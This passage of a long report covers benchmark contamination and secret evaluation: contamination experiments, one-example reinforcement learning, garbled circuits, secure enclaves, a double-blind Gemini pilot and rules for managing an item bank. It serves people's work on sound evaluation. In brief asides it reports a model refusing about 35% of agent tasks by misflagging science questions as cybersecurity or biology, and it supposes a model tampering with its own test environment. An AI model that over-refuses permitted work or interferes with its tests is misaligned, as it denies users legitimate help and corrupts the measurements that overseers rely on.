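| Qwen3 (8B) | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised scores on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points compared with clean data, about half the gain in the split-half experiment. Exact copies raised those scores by 7 and 12 points for the two Qwen models. Both models got at least 99% of the copied mysteries right, so they had both memorised those mysteries and learned something general.

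The Olmo result is the least solid of the three. Halfway through training, the contaminated model had no advantage on unseen mysteries. The gap at the end came partly from the clean model's fall from 57.4% to 51.0%. With two suspects, guessing gives 50%, so the clean model ended up no better than chance.

The "realistic" rate of four in 10,000 comes from MBPP, whose easy problems turn up in many places, but the researchers found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's data. They also duplicated all 125 mysteries at once, so one training example in twenty was a murder mystery. The experiment is a fair imitation of a developer that has half the bank and mixes it into its training data, but not of an accidental leak of one or two items.

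Still, the experiments give an evaluator a reason to check how its bank was made. Hiding the unused items can protect a bank of varied, separately written problems like MBPP quite well, but it does very little for a bank that one program generated from one template, no matter how many items it has or how securely the evaluator sends them.

### What a few items can teach

In all of these experiments, the researchers gave the model half of a benchmark. They didn't vary the number of seen items, so the results don't show what happens when a developer has seen 60 items out of 1,000, or only one. The model might learn most of the method from the first few mysteries, in which case releasing even a small number would spoil a bank like MuSR. Or it might need dozens before it improves.

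An evaluator can measure how much the seen items in its own bank teach about the unseen ones without showing any of them to anyone. On its own machines, it trains separate copies of an open-weight model on one, five, 20 and 60 items, then tests each copy on the rest. If training on 20 items raises the score on the others by ten points, the evaluator should stop counting unreleased items as fresh once it has released 20. The result is only a rough guide to a commercial model, which may learn more from each item or may already have learned the method.

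Reinforcement learning on a single problem can greatly improve a model's scores on other problems. In the kind used here, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on one problem. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave almost identical results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

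The training problem seems to have taught the model very little mathematics, so this may be less damaging than it sounds for a test that releases one item at a time. One of the two problems the researchers studied most closely is to find how fast the wind must blow to exert a certain pressure on a sail. The untrained model could already do nearly all of it, and 58% of its 128 attempts ended in 12.7, the correct answer to one decimal place. The answer key gave 12.8, so the training rewarded a slightly wrong answer, and the model still improved on other problems.

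Training on a single problem raised the MATH500 score by 30 points or more for nearly every problem the researchers tried, except two that the model hardly ever got right and so earned almost no reward for. Training on a problem from one area, such as geometry, often helped in others, such as algebra. The score also kept rising long after the model had learned to solve its one problem. With one of the problems, the average over the six benchmarks rose by another 9.9 points between training steps 500 and 2,000.

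Wang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to format. The model has to put its final answer in a marked box, and an untrained model that omits the box gets no credit for a correct solution. They report that format accounts for much of the gain from some single problems and a similarly large part of the gain from the full set, though the wind problem gave further improvement. When they trained with no reward for correct answers, only a term that encourages varied output, the MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points.

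Later work made the effect look even less like learning from the problem. *Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao and colleagues, 2025) trained a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with random rewards. The model's MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models. The researchers suggest that the Qwen model already had a useful habit of working through problems in the style of computer code, and that almost any reinforcement learning made it do so more often.

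The Qwen models had probably also seen the test. In another 2025 paper, *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 question. The model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have seen, only correct rewards steadily improved its performance.

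An evaluator therefore has little reason to fear that one released item will double a model's score. The gain came mostly from abilities the model already had, which the developer could have brought out with any public mathematics problem. Commercial developers already do a lot of reinforcement learning, so they have presumably achieved most of this gain without seeing any secret items.

### Small changes to familiar tasks

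If studying some items can improve a model's performance on similar ones, familiarity with a benchmark should also help with slightly altered versions of its tasks. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, tests this. They took programming tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE, and changed the requirements or the starting code, for example by allowing only lowercase filenames, then updated the reference solutions and automatic checks to match.

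DeepSWE is a good choice for this because its creators tried to prevent leaks. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 original tasks set in real software projects. The task writers never submitted their solutions to those projects, so data gathered from the projects shouldn't include the solutions.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison on the 89 tasks that the two benchmarks share. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the modified ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell by 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper interprets these drops as a sign that the models have adapted to specific tasks without improving as much at programming in general.

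That may be right, but the changes could also have made the tasks harder, since an extra requirement is one more thing to get wrong, even for a programmer who has never seen the original. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run both versions on a model that certainly hadn't trained on DeepSWE or anything made from it. If that model also lost 13 points, the drop would not be evidence that familiarity with the original tasks had helped the other models.

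*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites another study with clearer evidence of misplaced familiarity. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker edited a Terminal-Bench task file to contradict one of the hidden grading rules that Kimi K3.1 seemed to know, but the model kept applying the old rule. Its memory of the original task made it worse at a closely related one.

The results from MuSR and MaxxBench differ. The MuSR stories vary in their details, but one method solves them all, so a model that has studied some of them does better on the rest. In the Terminal-Bench case, the model had learned a detail, and when that detail changed, the knowledge hurt its performance. An evaluator that wants to make new items from old ones should change what the solver has to do, not just the names, numbers or scenery.

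### Training on the test task

A developer can also prepare for a test without seeing any of its items if it knows what kind of test to expect. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt called this *training on the test task* in a 2024 paper. If a benchmark uses four-option questions, for example, a developer can add thousands of other four-option questions to its training data. This makes the model look more capable than an equally good model that wasn't trained on the format, though it isn't cheating and doesn't count as contamination in the usual sense.

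Researchers compared more than 50 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models from after November 2023 scored higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions for each benchmark and tested them again. Most of the newer models' advantage disappeared, which suggests that it had come mainly from better preparation for the tests rather than from progress in how companies build models.

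The practice also affected *emergence*, the apparently sudden arrival of an ability once models reach a certain size. Small models that had seemed to be guessing on MMLU did better than chance after the practice, and scores rose more smoothly with size.

The first item released from a secret bank may be more valuable to a developer than later ones, because it reveals the format. The evaluator can remove this advantage by publishing practice items in the same format, with answers, before testing anyone. The practice items shouldn't come from the same families as the secret ones, or they'd give away much more than the format.

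In 2025, Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt generalized the original remedy into a procedure they call *train-before-test*, in which the evaluator trains every model on the same practice data for a benchmark before measuring its score. When they tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks, the model rankings became much more consistent across benchmarks. But an outside evaluator usually can't train a commercial model, so it would need the developer's help to test the leading systems this way. The procedure also measures how well a model performs after this extra training, while most customers will use the model as released.

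Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, similarly distinguish competence at exams from ability that carries over to unfamiliar tasks. To look for signs of exam competence, they have one copy of a model pass a multiple-choice question to another copy, either as faithfully as it can or after deleting parts, rewording it and adding irrelevant text. Several copies can each pass on their own damaged version, and the last copy answers from all of them together. Several models answered better from damaged questions than from intact ones, although damage shouldn't improve the answers. Song and colleagues suspect that the various rewordings prompt the models to recall leaked questions.

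I don't think

 the experiment can establish this. Several rewordings also give the last copy several chances to understand the question, and the single "faithful" copy may leave something out. The test used only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be luck as well.

### When a better score on unseen items is deserved

One could argue that none of this is a problem, because a model that studies some items and then does better on others it has never seen has generalised, and a test ought to reward that. Spiesberger and colleagues raise a version of this objection themselves. Developers may prefer to include every common task in the training data rather than aim for models that cope with entirely unfamiliar tasks, and customers may be happy with the result.

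The reply is right for some item banks. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can fill in ordinary tax returns, using a fair sample of the returns people file. A developer that studies 60 of them and trains a model that handles the rest has built what the customer wants. It doesn't matter that the returns resemble each other, because next year's will resemble them too.

Some test items matter mainly as a sign of a broader ability. People use MuSR's computer-generated murder mysteries, for example, because they hope that a model that does well on them can reason through long, messy texts in general. If training on 125 mysteries improves only the model's score on the other 125, the higher score overstates that general ability, even though none of the unseen items leaked.

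We can tell these cases apart by checking whether the gain extends to related benchmarks. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, a bigger gain than on MBPP's own unseen half. This doesn't prove that the model became a better software engineer, because HumanEval also consists of short Python problems. It does suggest that the model got better at writing short Python functions, and that improvement should count on a test of that skill.

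The evidence that the MuSR gains were shallow is weaker than it looks. TrueDetective scores stayed flat at about 28%, but guessing gives about 24%, so the benchmark may have been too hard for Olmo 3 to show any improvement. The contaminated Qwen3 model did improve modestly on TrueDetective in the runs with the smaller dose. ARC-Challenge, the comparison for ZebraLogic, asks science questions, so there was little reason to expect practice on logic grids to help much. Coding benchmarks offer some further evidence that gains from practising on a benchmark are shallow. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites work by Shibaev and colleagues in which optimising for one coding benchmark gave limited gains on others.

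Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting results on a related benchmark alongside each main one, from the same field and easy enough that the model scores well above chance. An evaluator with a secret bank could do this by commissioning a second, smaller set of items from writers who haven't seen the first. If a developer's next model gains 15 points on the main bank and 12 on the second set, it has probably improved at the skill. A gain of only one point on the second set would more likely mean that the model has learned the main bank's families, and the evaluator would need new families before trusting the score again.

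## Hiding even the tested item from the developer

The developer can read at least one item whether the evaluator uses oblivious transfer or an ordinary connection. Even one item may reveal the test's format or the method behind a family of items. Some designs avoid this by letting a model answer items that its developer never sees. These designs take more work than sending an item, and the evaluator still has to trust somebody or something.

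### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, use sets to define the problem. The developer has a set of things it wants to keep private, P_D, and a set of things it requires from the evaluator, R_D. The evaluator has corresponding sets, P_E and R_E. If P_D and R_E overlap, the evaluator requires something the developer wants to hide, which is a privacy problem. If P_E and R_D also overlap, the two sides have a *mutual privacy problem*.

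The developer's private information includes the model's weights, its internal design, the training methods and data, and the details of its safety measures. Evaluators could use nearly all of this, and they need some of it for certain kinds of test. The evaluator's private information includes the test items and sometimes the marking method, since a developer that knows the marking method can train the model to score well under it.

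Bucknall and colleagues think the developer may not need to read the test items, but it does want assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and keeping what it learns secure. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator. The model also has to receive a question to answer it, but the company's staff don't need to see it. The weights and the item therefore have to be combined somewhere the developer can't read the item and the evaluator can't read the weights.

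Evaluators can't easily insist on such a place, because most outside testing is voluntary and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

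### Whom each arrangement asks you to trust

In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) built a platform that can run a private test in five ways, which differ mainly in who must be trusted to keep the items secret.

| Arrangement | Who can read the items | Who can read the weights | What keeps the items secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Evaluator and developer | Developer | The developer's promise not to keep or use them |
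| Open weights on the evaluator's machine | Evaluator | Everyone | The evaluator's own security |
| Trusted third party | Evaluator and third party | Developer and third party | The third party's honesty and security |
| Two-party computation | Evaluator | Developer | Cryptography, and in the fastest versions both sides following the rules |
| Secure enclave | Evaluator | Developer | The chip, the software inside it and whoever has the machine |

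With open weights, the evaluator can run the model itself and reveal nothing about the test items to the developer. But readers of the score then have to trust the evaluator. It runs the test alone on items that nobody else can see, and it could make mistakes or invent the result.

A third party can check both sides. In July, NIST (2026) announced such a programme, AITE. Companies volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on unseen data in a closed-off environment. NIST promises that nobody will use the evaluation data to train a model. The first three tasks involve image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

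But the third party sees everything, so a single break-in could expose both the weights and the items. Bucknall and colleagues expect this arrangement to be harder politically than technically, because developers would have to give up some control over how outsiders test their models. A developer that won't give its weights to an evaluator may not want to give them to a third party either.

### Oblivious transfer inside a garbled circuit

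*Two-party computation* replaces the referee with cryptography. Two parties compute a result from their private inputs, and neither learns anything except the result. In a model test, the developer supplies the weights and the evaluator supplies the item.

The classic method, from the 1980s, is the *garbled circuit*. It relies on the fact that a computer can do any calculation with simple gates that each take in two bits and output one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 0.

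For example, a circuit might have a single AND gate whose inputs are one bit of the developer's weights and one bit of the evaluator's question. The developer makes two random keys for each of the three wires: W0 and W1 for the weight bit, Q0 and Q1 for the question bit, and R0 and R1 for the result. It then encrypts the correct result key under each pair of input keys.

| Weight bit | Question bit | Result | Encrypted row |
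|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | R0, locked with W0 and Q0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | R0, locked with W0 and Q1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | R0, locked with W1 and Q0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | R1, locked with W1 and Q1 |

Suppose the weight bit and the question bit are both 1.

1. The developer shuffles the four encrypted rows and sends them to the evaluator, along with W1. The key is a random string, so the evaluator can't tell whether it stands for 0 or 1.
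2. The evaluator needs Q1. If it asked for Q1 openly, it would reveal its question bit, so the two sides run a two-message oblivious transfer. The evaluator receives Q1, and the developer doesn't learn which key it took.
3. With W1 and Q1, the evaluator can open only one row, which contains R1.
4. The developer supplies a list that translates the result keys into bits, and the evaluator reads off a 1.

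In a bigger circuit, the evaluator would use R1 as an input key for the next gate and translate only the final output keys.

The developer can't send both Q0 and Q1, because the evaluator could then run the circuit on any question and compare the results. Even with one key, the evaluator in this example learns the weight bit, since the result could be 1 only if the weight bit was 1. This is unavoidable because the weight bit follows from the result itself. But a real model has billions of weights, and one answer reveals very little about any of them.

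A garbled circuit swaps the two sides' roles in oblivious transfer. When an evaluator uses oblivious transfer to deliver items, it is the sender, and choice privacy hurts it more than it helps. In a garbled circuit, the evaluator is the receiver and its "choices" are the bits of the secret question, so choice privacy keeps the question secret. The developer is the sender, and sender privacy helps protect its weights.

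A ten-kilobyte item has 80,000 bits, and OT extension can run that many transfers in less than a tenth of a second. The gates require far more resources. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 500 AND gates, and each garbled AND gate takes 32 bytes even in a very compact form. A model with seven billion weights does roughly seven billion multiplications for every token (a word or part of a word) it processes, so each token requires more than 100 terabytes of garbled gates. The developer also has to garble everything again for each question. Otherwise, the evaluator would collect both keys for some wires, just as a developer can when it makes two requests with the same twenty keys.

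A dishonest developer could garble the wrong circuit, for instance one that copies the question into the answer. If the evaluator then shared the answer, the developer would learn the item. The evaluator can guard against this by having the developer garble many copies of the circuit, then opening a random selection to check them before using the rest. The extra copies require more computation and communication.

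### What TRUCE measured in 2024

Rajore and colleagues used EzPC, a system built on newer techniques that need far less data than a garbled circuit for this kind of work. They ran each model on machines with Nvidia's H100 graphics processors, first without protection, then in a secure enclave, and then under two-party computation. These are their results for three language models. The last column divides the total traffic by the number of samples.

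| Model and test | Unprotected | Enclave | Two-party computation | Two-party traffic per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base on SST2 | 0.0014 s | 0.0016 s | 1.3 s | 0.8 GB |
| Airavata on IndicXNLI | 0.0083 s | 0.0085 s | 12.2 s | 15 GB |
| Llama2-7B on LAMBADA | 0.0530 s | 0.0535 s | 12.3 s | 39 GB |

For Llama2-7B, the enclave added about 1% to the running time, while two-party computation multiplied it by about 230. At these speeds, the 5,153 samples of LAMBADA would take less than five minutes unprotected and nearly 18 hours under two-party computation. The two machines in two-party computation would also exchange 199 terabytes, whereas the enclave needed 25.5 gigabytes to load the model and the test once.

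The slowdown factors are rough. Each timing for a language model is an average over ten samples of 100 tokens. Airavata and Llama2-7B took almost the same time under two-party computation, but Airavata was more than six times faster without it, so its slowdown factor is much higher, at about 1,460.

Rajore and colleagues call this overhead "tractable", and it may be for this test. The machines had a connection of 24 gigabits a second, and an evaluator might well accept an overnight run. But in LAMBADA, a model only has to supply the last word of a passage. To write a long answer, a model has to run its whole network again for each token. If each pass took just one second, an answer of 10,000 tokens would take nearly three hours.

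The figures are also from 2024, and the paper notes that the traffic needed for such protocols has been falling every year. Faster protocols wouldn't remove two other obstacles. Methods of this type assume both sides know the model's architecture, which commercial developers often keep secret. The most efficient ones also assume both sides run the agreed code faithfully.

### How an enclave proves what it is running

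A *secure enclave* is hardware that encrypts what runs inside it and signs a statement of which software is running. Trask and colleagues explain that Intel and AMD burn secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The companies also publish certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

Each time an enclave starts, the chip makes a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. If the cloud company that owns the machine looked at that memory, it would find only scrambled data.

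The signed statement is called an *attestation*. Each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, hashes the next layer before handing over control, and the chip signs the resulting list of hashes. The evaluator sends its items only if every hash matches software it trusts. The evaluator also supplies a fresh random number that must appear in the attestation, so nobody can replay an old attestation. The attestation includes a public key that the enclave made when it started. The evaluator ties its encrypted connection to that key, so another machine can't collect the items by presenting a copied attestation.

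A hash identifies a piece of software but doesn't show what it does, so the evaluator also needs the source code and a *reproducible build*, a way of compiling the code that always produces exactly the same file. Anyone can then rebuild the software and check that its hash matches the one in the attestation. Intel and AMD keep the code for the lowest layers secret, so evaluators can't check those layers this way and have to trust the companies. Trask and colleagues point out that every customer gets the same low-level code, which makes it hard to target one customer with a special version.

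Attestation covers the software only as it loads. An administrator who could log in remotely could change the code afterwards, so the operating system has to run without remote login, keyboard or screen. Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help with tests of very advanced models, because a model that tampered with its own test environment would change the hash and immediately halt the enclave. But the mechanism they describe computes hashes only during loading, so it wouldn't detect a later change. The enclave would need a further check while it runs.

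### Two owners and one enclave

Cloud companies offer enclaves so that a customer doesn't have to trust the cloud company. A private model test also has to protect two customers from each other. If both read and approve the program before it runs, they can each send in their secrets and wait for the result.

But the code that runs a commercial model is also a trade secret, and an evaluator may want to hide its marking code. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send anything over a network. The evaluator therefore knows that the hidden code can't transmit the items, even though it doesn't know what the code computes.

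Hidden code can still affect the results, which leave the enclave. A hidden part of the developer's program could copy the question into the answer using only permitted operations. This does no harm if only the evaluator receives the answers, so the two sides need to agree on who gets the output before they approve anything.

PySyft, free software from the non-profit organisation OpenMined, manages the exchange.

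1. One side rents a machine and starts the enclave. This gives it one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
2. Both sides request an attestation and check it.
3. If their programs have to work closely together, each side uploads a mock version of its model or test, so the other can write compatible code.
4. Each side uploads its real code, with any hidden parts, and its weights or items.
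5. Each side reviews the other's code, including proof that the hidden parts use only permitted functions. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the two sides have agreed on.

The first trial of this system, in 2024, tested the technology with no real secrets to protect. Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used it to run GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, on five rows of a public set of biology questions. Bucknall and colleagues report that the evaluator could see the model's architecture but not its weights.

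### Testing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it double-blind because the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts. Two evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on auditing AI companies, used prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

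The MLCommons prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how models respond to dangerous or abusive requests, including ones about chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The pilot drew on MLCommons' reserve of prompts that no model had ever processed. The people who supplied the prompts had signed non-disclosure agreements, and even MLCommons' own working groups generally hadn't seen them. A leak during the pilot would therefore have made these prompts less useful for future tests.

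The test ran on one Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor encrypting the main memory. Google sent the weights into the enclave. AVERI encrypted the prompts before the test, decrypted the model's responses afterwards and had its own staff judge them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses.

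Trask and colleagues' general design would send the evaluator only summary statistics, but AVERI received the full responses. It probably needed them for this kind of test, since someone has to read a response to decide whether it is dangerous. Full responses also let the evaluator notice a broken prompt or a model that refuses everything. The developer gives up little by sharing them, because an API would have returned the same text.

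The pilot shows that two organisations can run such a test, but we can't judge the model's safety from it because the technical report doesn't give the number of prompts or the model's scores. Legal agreements and code review were a bigger difficulty than computing power, and an evaluator testing ten developers would have to go through them with each one. The report cites an overhead of less than 5% for the enclave, which fits the small slowdown TRUCE measured for Llama2-7B.

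Bigger models will also need more hardware. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 in the pilot's set-up has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 13 of them. The enclave would then have to extend over many processors with encrypted connections between them, which Trask and colleagues name as their next goal.

### How much trust in Google remained

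The pilot fell short of the design in three ways, all of which Trask and colleagues report.

Google would have needed a great deal of extra engineering to run the model using only open-source components, so it kept some proprietary code. AVERI accepted this arrangement knowing that it could neither inspect all of the proprietary code nor confine it to the list of permitted functions.

The operating system inside the enclave also lacked a reproducible build. Google publishes its source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so outsiders can't repeat it to confirm that the published source produces the published hash.

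Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An evaluator would prefer not to rely on Google to confirm that Google's machine is running the right software.

These gaps matter more because the cloud belonged to Google, the company that was not supposed to see the prompts. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer conspire. In an ordinary business deal, the cloud company is a third party with little reason to want the data. Here, Google also supplied the model, part of the code that nobody else could inspect, the operating system, the building and the verification service.

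To see the evaluator's prompts in this set-up, Google would have had to cheat on purpose, in a way that its own engineers might notice and report. Isaac and colleagues' claim that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore too strong, but the set-up is still a real improvement on a no-logging promise. Most worries about contamination concern accidents, such as a log file that somebody forgets to delete and later adds to a training set. Prompts that are readable only inside a temporary enclave are much less likely to end up in a training set.

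An evaluator that wants more than this could ask for the enclave to run in another company's cloud, and could check the chip's signature directly against Intel's certificates. The developer would then have to trust that company's machines with its weights, which it may find even less acceptable.

### When the hardware fails

An enclave's security depends on keeping the chip's secrets inside the chip. If someone extracts a chip's signing key, they can sign an attestation for software that isn't running in an enclave. The evaluator would see a valid signature and the correct hashes, then send its items to an ordinary computer that records them. Trask and colleagues say that a leak of these secrets, or careless handling of the manufacturer's certification keys, breaks the root of trust.

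Security researchers have repeatedly extracted protected data or keys from enclaves in the laboratory, sometimes by attaching equipment to the memory of a machine in their possession. Manufacturers can fix many flaws with a software update, but it's harder to defend a machine against someone who can open it. The evaluator therefore has to assume both that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't conspire and that nobody with access to the machine has found a way in without the manufacturer's help.

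This risk is probably acceptable for most question banks. A large company would risk a scandal by stealing a few thousand test questions, and an evaluator can refuse to use machines with outdated firmware. The risk is harder to accept for dangerous items, such as detailed questions about biological weapons, because hostile governments might want them too. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends combining enclaves with legal agreements and physical safeguards, such as testing on site, so that secrecy doesn't depend on the chip alone.

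Because an enclave might leak, sending few items at a time is still useful even when the items are meant to stay hidden. If the enclave works, an evaluator could run its whole bank of 2,000 items in every test without exposing any of them. But if it leaks, the developer gets the whole bank. Sending 100 items at a time gives a less precise score but limits the loss to those 100.

### What a sealed test leaves open

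A developer that sees enough scores from a sealed test can still tune its models to the hidden items without reading any of them. The enclave must also keep the model off the open internet. A programming task can run inside the enclave with its automatic checks, but a task that requires live web browsing can't be kept private this way.

Hidden items are also harder to challenge. A developer that can read a test may notice an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic on an early outside audit of one of its models by the group now called METR. After reading the final report, Anthropic realised it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can tell evaluators more about its model without seeing the test. They accept that evaluators may waste some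 time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but think the evaluators' independence is worth that time.

Rajore and colleagues want an independent auditor to be able to check the quality of a private benchmark, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest an official body that accredits evaluators. An enclave can do part of this checking. If the evaluator has published the root of a Merkle tree, a program approved by both sides can verify inside the enclave that every item belongs to the committed bank. The developer then knows, without seeing any items, that the evaluator didn't write special questions for it.

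Even good test questions may not support the conclusion someone draws from them. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), proposes asking what someone is claiming about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. If a model responds safely to 99% of AILuminate's hidden prompts, that is good evidence about how it handles single requests of that kind, but poor evidence that it is safe to put in charge of a company's email, however carefully the evaluator hid the prompts.

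Readers of a score also need to know that the tested model is the one on sale. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk of a swapped model to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's cars contained software that detected official tests from signs such as steering wheel position and air pressure, and ran the full emission controls only during those tests. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and could supply a different version of the model.

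An enclave can compute a hash of the weights it has loaded and publish the hash with the score. This would identify the model version without revealing anything useful about it. Customers could use the hash to check the model they are served only if the developer also ran that model in enclaves that attest to the same hash. Until developers do that, customers have to trust the developer's claim that the model behind its API is the one that was tested.

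## Running a bank over many tests and noticing when it has leaked

An evaluator that tests models through an API uses up part of its bank every time. It needs rules for which items to release, and a way to notice when a developer has learned more from them than it should. Suppose the bank has 2,000 items in 100 families of 20, and each test takes 100 items. The evaluator could run it like this:

1. Group the items by family.
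2. Pick 50 families at random and seal them, which keeps their 1,000 items out of ordinary tests.
3. Draw each test from the other 50 families, two items from each.
4. Run every item in a fresh session, without memory or open internet.
5. Log everyone who could have recorded the item.
6. Retire the item.
7. Write replacements, including whole new families.

The evaluator should finish the grouping and sealing before it tests any model, and include the list of sealed families in its published commitment. Otherwise it could wait for the scores and then choose which families to call sealed.

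### Sealing and drawing

Writers can label each item with the method that solves it. This takes little work, but two writers may use different names for the same idea. A language model can also compare the items, as long as it runs on the evaluator's own machines. When it's unclear whether two families share a method, it's safer to merge them. If sealed and open items share a method, a developer can learn it from the open ones, and a later comparison of the two sets won't reveal this.

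Sealing half the families leaves enough open items for ten tests. Sealing only ten families would leave enough for 18 tests, but a single check for leaks could use up all ten sealed families. The evaluator has to choose which families to seal at random, because sealing its best-written items would create a difference between the sealed and open items before anything had leaked.

Each test can take two items from every open family, or all 20 items from five families. Items in the same family tend to be hard or easy for the same models, so the second design gives a less precise score. If a test takes m items from each family, and results on two items from the same family have correlation ρ, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.1, which is only an assumption, the standard error for a model with 70% accuracy is 4.8 points in the first design and 7.8 points in the second.

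But the first design shows the developer a sample of every open family in a single test. If studying one item raises scores on related items by ten points, the next model's score may be about ten points too high. If each test uses five whole families instead, the developer doesn't see the other 45, and the evaluator can discard the five it used. The better choice depends on how much studying one item helps with others in its family, which the evaluator can measure by training an open-weight model. Drawing two items from each family suits a varied bank like MBPP, and the rest of this example uses that design.

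### Sessions, searches and the log

A fresh session for each item prevents earlier items from influencing later answers. Longer sessions are closer to how people use AI assistants, and some tests need them. In some ARC-AGI-3 runs, the ARC Prize Foundation lets the model use its provider's tools for long sessions in addition to its own notes. These tools may bring out the model's best performance, but they can preserve reasoning between requests in a form that outsiders, including the evaluator, can't read.

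Turning off the internet keeps search queries from leaking items, but it also takes away a tool that researchers use every day. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes tests in which models could search the web. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch, the research group that built it, considered searching fair because the problems aren't public and mathematicians look up papers too. Keeping the problems private addresses the risk that a model will find the answers online, but a search query that quotes a question could still leak it. An evaluator could instead give the model a locally saved collection of papers.

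The log should cover other parties besides the developer. If the evaluator uses another company's model to grade the answers, that company receives the item and its answer key. If an open-weight model runs on a rented service, the service's owner could keep the prompts.

The log should also record which model answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes an evaluation of Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. The evaluators reported that it refused about 35% of the tasks. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology, and Claude Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log event but not in the response, so an evaluator who saved only the responses could have credited one model with another's work.

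### When to use an item again

The safest rule is to use each item once, but comparisons between models are more precise when they share items. If two models' results on an item have a correlation of 0.5, giving them the same items reduces the standard error of the difference by about 30%.

The evaluator can get most of this benefit by testing several companies' models on the same 100 items in one round and retiring the items afterwards. Each company must name a finished model before the round begins, so nobody can train on the items between one test and the next. A company that misses the round is tested on fresh items, which makes its comparison with the others less precise.

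Comparing this year's model with next year's is harder. The evaluator can run both on next year's items, which are new to the old model too because its weights haven't changed. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) describe a public benchmark that works this way. They planned to keep at most 50 models on the leaderboard and run them all on about 200 questions each month. The evaluator can't do this if the developer has withdrawn its old model. It could then give the old items to a rival's new model, if the rival has never received them, but it shouldn't give them to the old model's developer, which has had a year to train on them.

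Retirement creates a steady need for new items. Suppose the evaluator runs three rounds and one leak check a year. The leak check takes another 100 items from the open families and ten from each of 20 sealed families, bringing the year's total to 600. Those 20 families are no longer sealed, so their remaining 200 items can move to the open side. To restore the bank, the evaluator needs 30 new families of 20 items each, with 20 families for the sealed side and 10 for the open side.

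New items in old families would take less work to write, but a developer may already know how to solve them. White and colleagues replace the oldest and the easiest tasks first. This keeps a benchmark difficult, but a model's score can then fall because the questions got harder, so the evaluator has to rerun older models before interpreting a change in scores.

### Comparing used and sealed families

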